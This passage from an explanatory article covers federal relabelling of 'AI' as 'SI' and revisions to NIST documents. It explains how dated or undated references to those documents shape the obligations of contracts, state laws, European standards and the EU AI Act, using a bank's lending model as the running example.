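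The critics are right. The administration's argument fits the most capable models reasonably well, but the definition it borrowed also covers very simple systems. People who worry about machines that surpass humans have also lost a clear term for such machines, at least in federal documents. A compliance officer at the bank could see "SI systems" in the title of a NIST publication, assume it was about some future technology, and not read it.

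### Whether only the words moved

NIST published a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in November 2026, only 20 months after the previous edition, so comparing the two is a good test of how much the order changed. NIST's summaries of the two are nearly identical in places, but the 2025 summary refers to the security of "AI systems" and the new one refers to "SI systems".

The draft changes the content as well as the name. Its additions on agentic systems would make sense under either name, since companies now give AI agents far more access than they did in early 2025.

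NIST also moved the taxonomy to a different numbering series, from AI 100-2 to SP 2400-102. The new number and the new term make the document harder to find. NIST announced the draft in a bulletin that never uses the term "AI", so a bank employee with an email alert for "NIST AI" might not have heard about it before the comment period closed.

| Change | What happened to the label | What happened to the substance |
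|---|---|---|
| Institute renamed, June 2025 | Lost "safety" | More emphasis on national security; testing before release continued |
| AI RMF revision ordered, July 2025 | Nothing | Nothing as of August 2026; NIST could remove whole outcomes |
| Consortium renamed, May 2026 | Lost "safety" | Priorities had already changed by March 2025 |
| "SI" order, September 2026 | "AI" became "SI" in new federal documents | Nothing unless Congress changes the statutes |
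| Draft attack taxonomy, November 2026 | "SI" and a new number | More on agentic systems |

The September order has attracted the most attention of these changes but has so far had the least effect on anyone's obligations. The revision of the AI RMF has attracted much less attention, but it could remove some of suppliers' current contractual obligations.

### Citing a NIST document with or without a date

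How much these changes affect a contract, a law or another standard depends on how that text refers to NIST. In ETSI, ISO and IEC standards, a dated reference, which gives a year, edition or version, means only that version, while an undated reference means the latest version, including any amendments.

EN 304 223 uses dated references to NIST's AI RMF and taxonomy, so none of NIST's changes has altered the ETSI standard. Both references are now out of date, but this matters little because they are only informative.

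Texas took the opposite approach by tying the defence in its AI law to the "most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile. If NIST removed the material on misinformation from that profile, the defence would become easier to use without a vote in the Texas legislature. Courts in some states are wary of statutes that adopt another body's future texts in advance, because the legislature is in effect giving that body part of its job.

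Contracts are the most exposed to these changes, since the parties often don't specify a version. For example, a lender's contract with the bank might call for a comparison of approvals under Measure 2.11. If NIST later deletes or renumbers that subcategory, the contract's meaning will depend on its wording. The table shows what each wording would probably mean.

| Wording in the contract | After the deletion | Main drawback |
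|---|---|---|
| "AI RMF 1.0 (January 2023)" | The bank must still compare approvals | The text grows old |
| "The latest version of the AI RMF" | The duty may disappear | Neither side knows what it is agreeing to |
| "The NIST AI RMF" | The two sides argue about which version they meant | Lawyers' fees |
| "AI RMF 1.0, or a later version that both parties accept in writing" | The bank must still compare approvals until both agree otherwise | Somebody has to follow NIST's revisions |

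The last wording is best for most contracts. In their own standards, ISO and IEC require drafters to include a date when they cite a numbered clause, because the numbers may change. The parties should also attach a copy of the document, because NIST warns that it may update the framework's web pages as new versions appear. A link that led to version 1.0 at signing could lead to something else a year later.

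Lists of attacks are an exception, because an old list gives attackers an advantage. A lender could require the bank to test against the 2025 edition of the taxonomy and to review any successor within six months. The word "successor" matters because the new draft has a different number. If the clause referred only to "the latest edition of NIST AI 100-2", the bank could argue that the series ended in 2025.

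In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey advises organisations to expect "SI" in federal material while state laws, contracts and vendor questionnaires continue to use "AI". The two terms may not always cover the same systems. The bank does not need to rename its inventory of AI systems, but it could add a definition to its contracts, such as "'AI system' has the meaning given in ISO/IEC 22989:2022, whatever term a government agency uses for such systems." Including the year ties the definition to the 2022 edition of the standard.

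NIST may face the same problem, because its draft on AI documentation is meant for SC 42, whose standards all use "artificial intelligence". If the revised draft says "super intelligence", somebody will have to change it back to "artificial intelligence".

### Political changes to European definitions

European definitions are also open to political change. The European Parliament and the Council can amend the AI Act's definition of an AI system, as they can any other part of the law. The Commission can change the list of high-risk uses without a full amendment, unless Parliament or the Council objects. To remove credit scoring, for example, it would have to find that such systems no longer pose a significant risk and that removing them wouldn't reduce overall protection. Most of the Act's requirements would then no longer apply to the loan model, however robust or explainable it was.

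This process is slower and more public than an executive order, but it can have far greater effects. The Digital Omnibus delayed the start of the bank's duties by 16 months, while Trump's order has not changed any of them.

An amendment could also make the standards out of date. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 took its definition of "AI system" from the Act. If legislators narrowed or widened that definition, CEN and CENELEC would have to revise the standard, and the Commission would have to cite the new edition. Until then, a provider could follow the cited standard fully and still be using a definition that no longer matched the Act.
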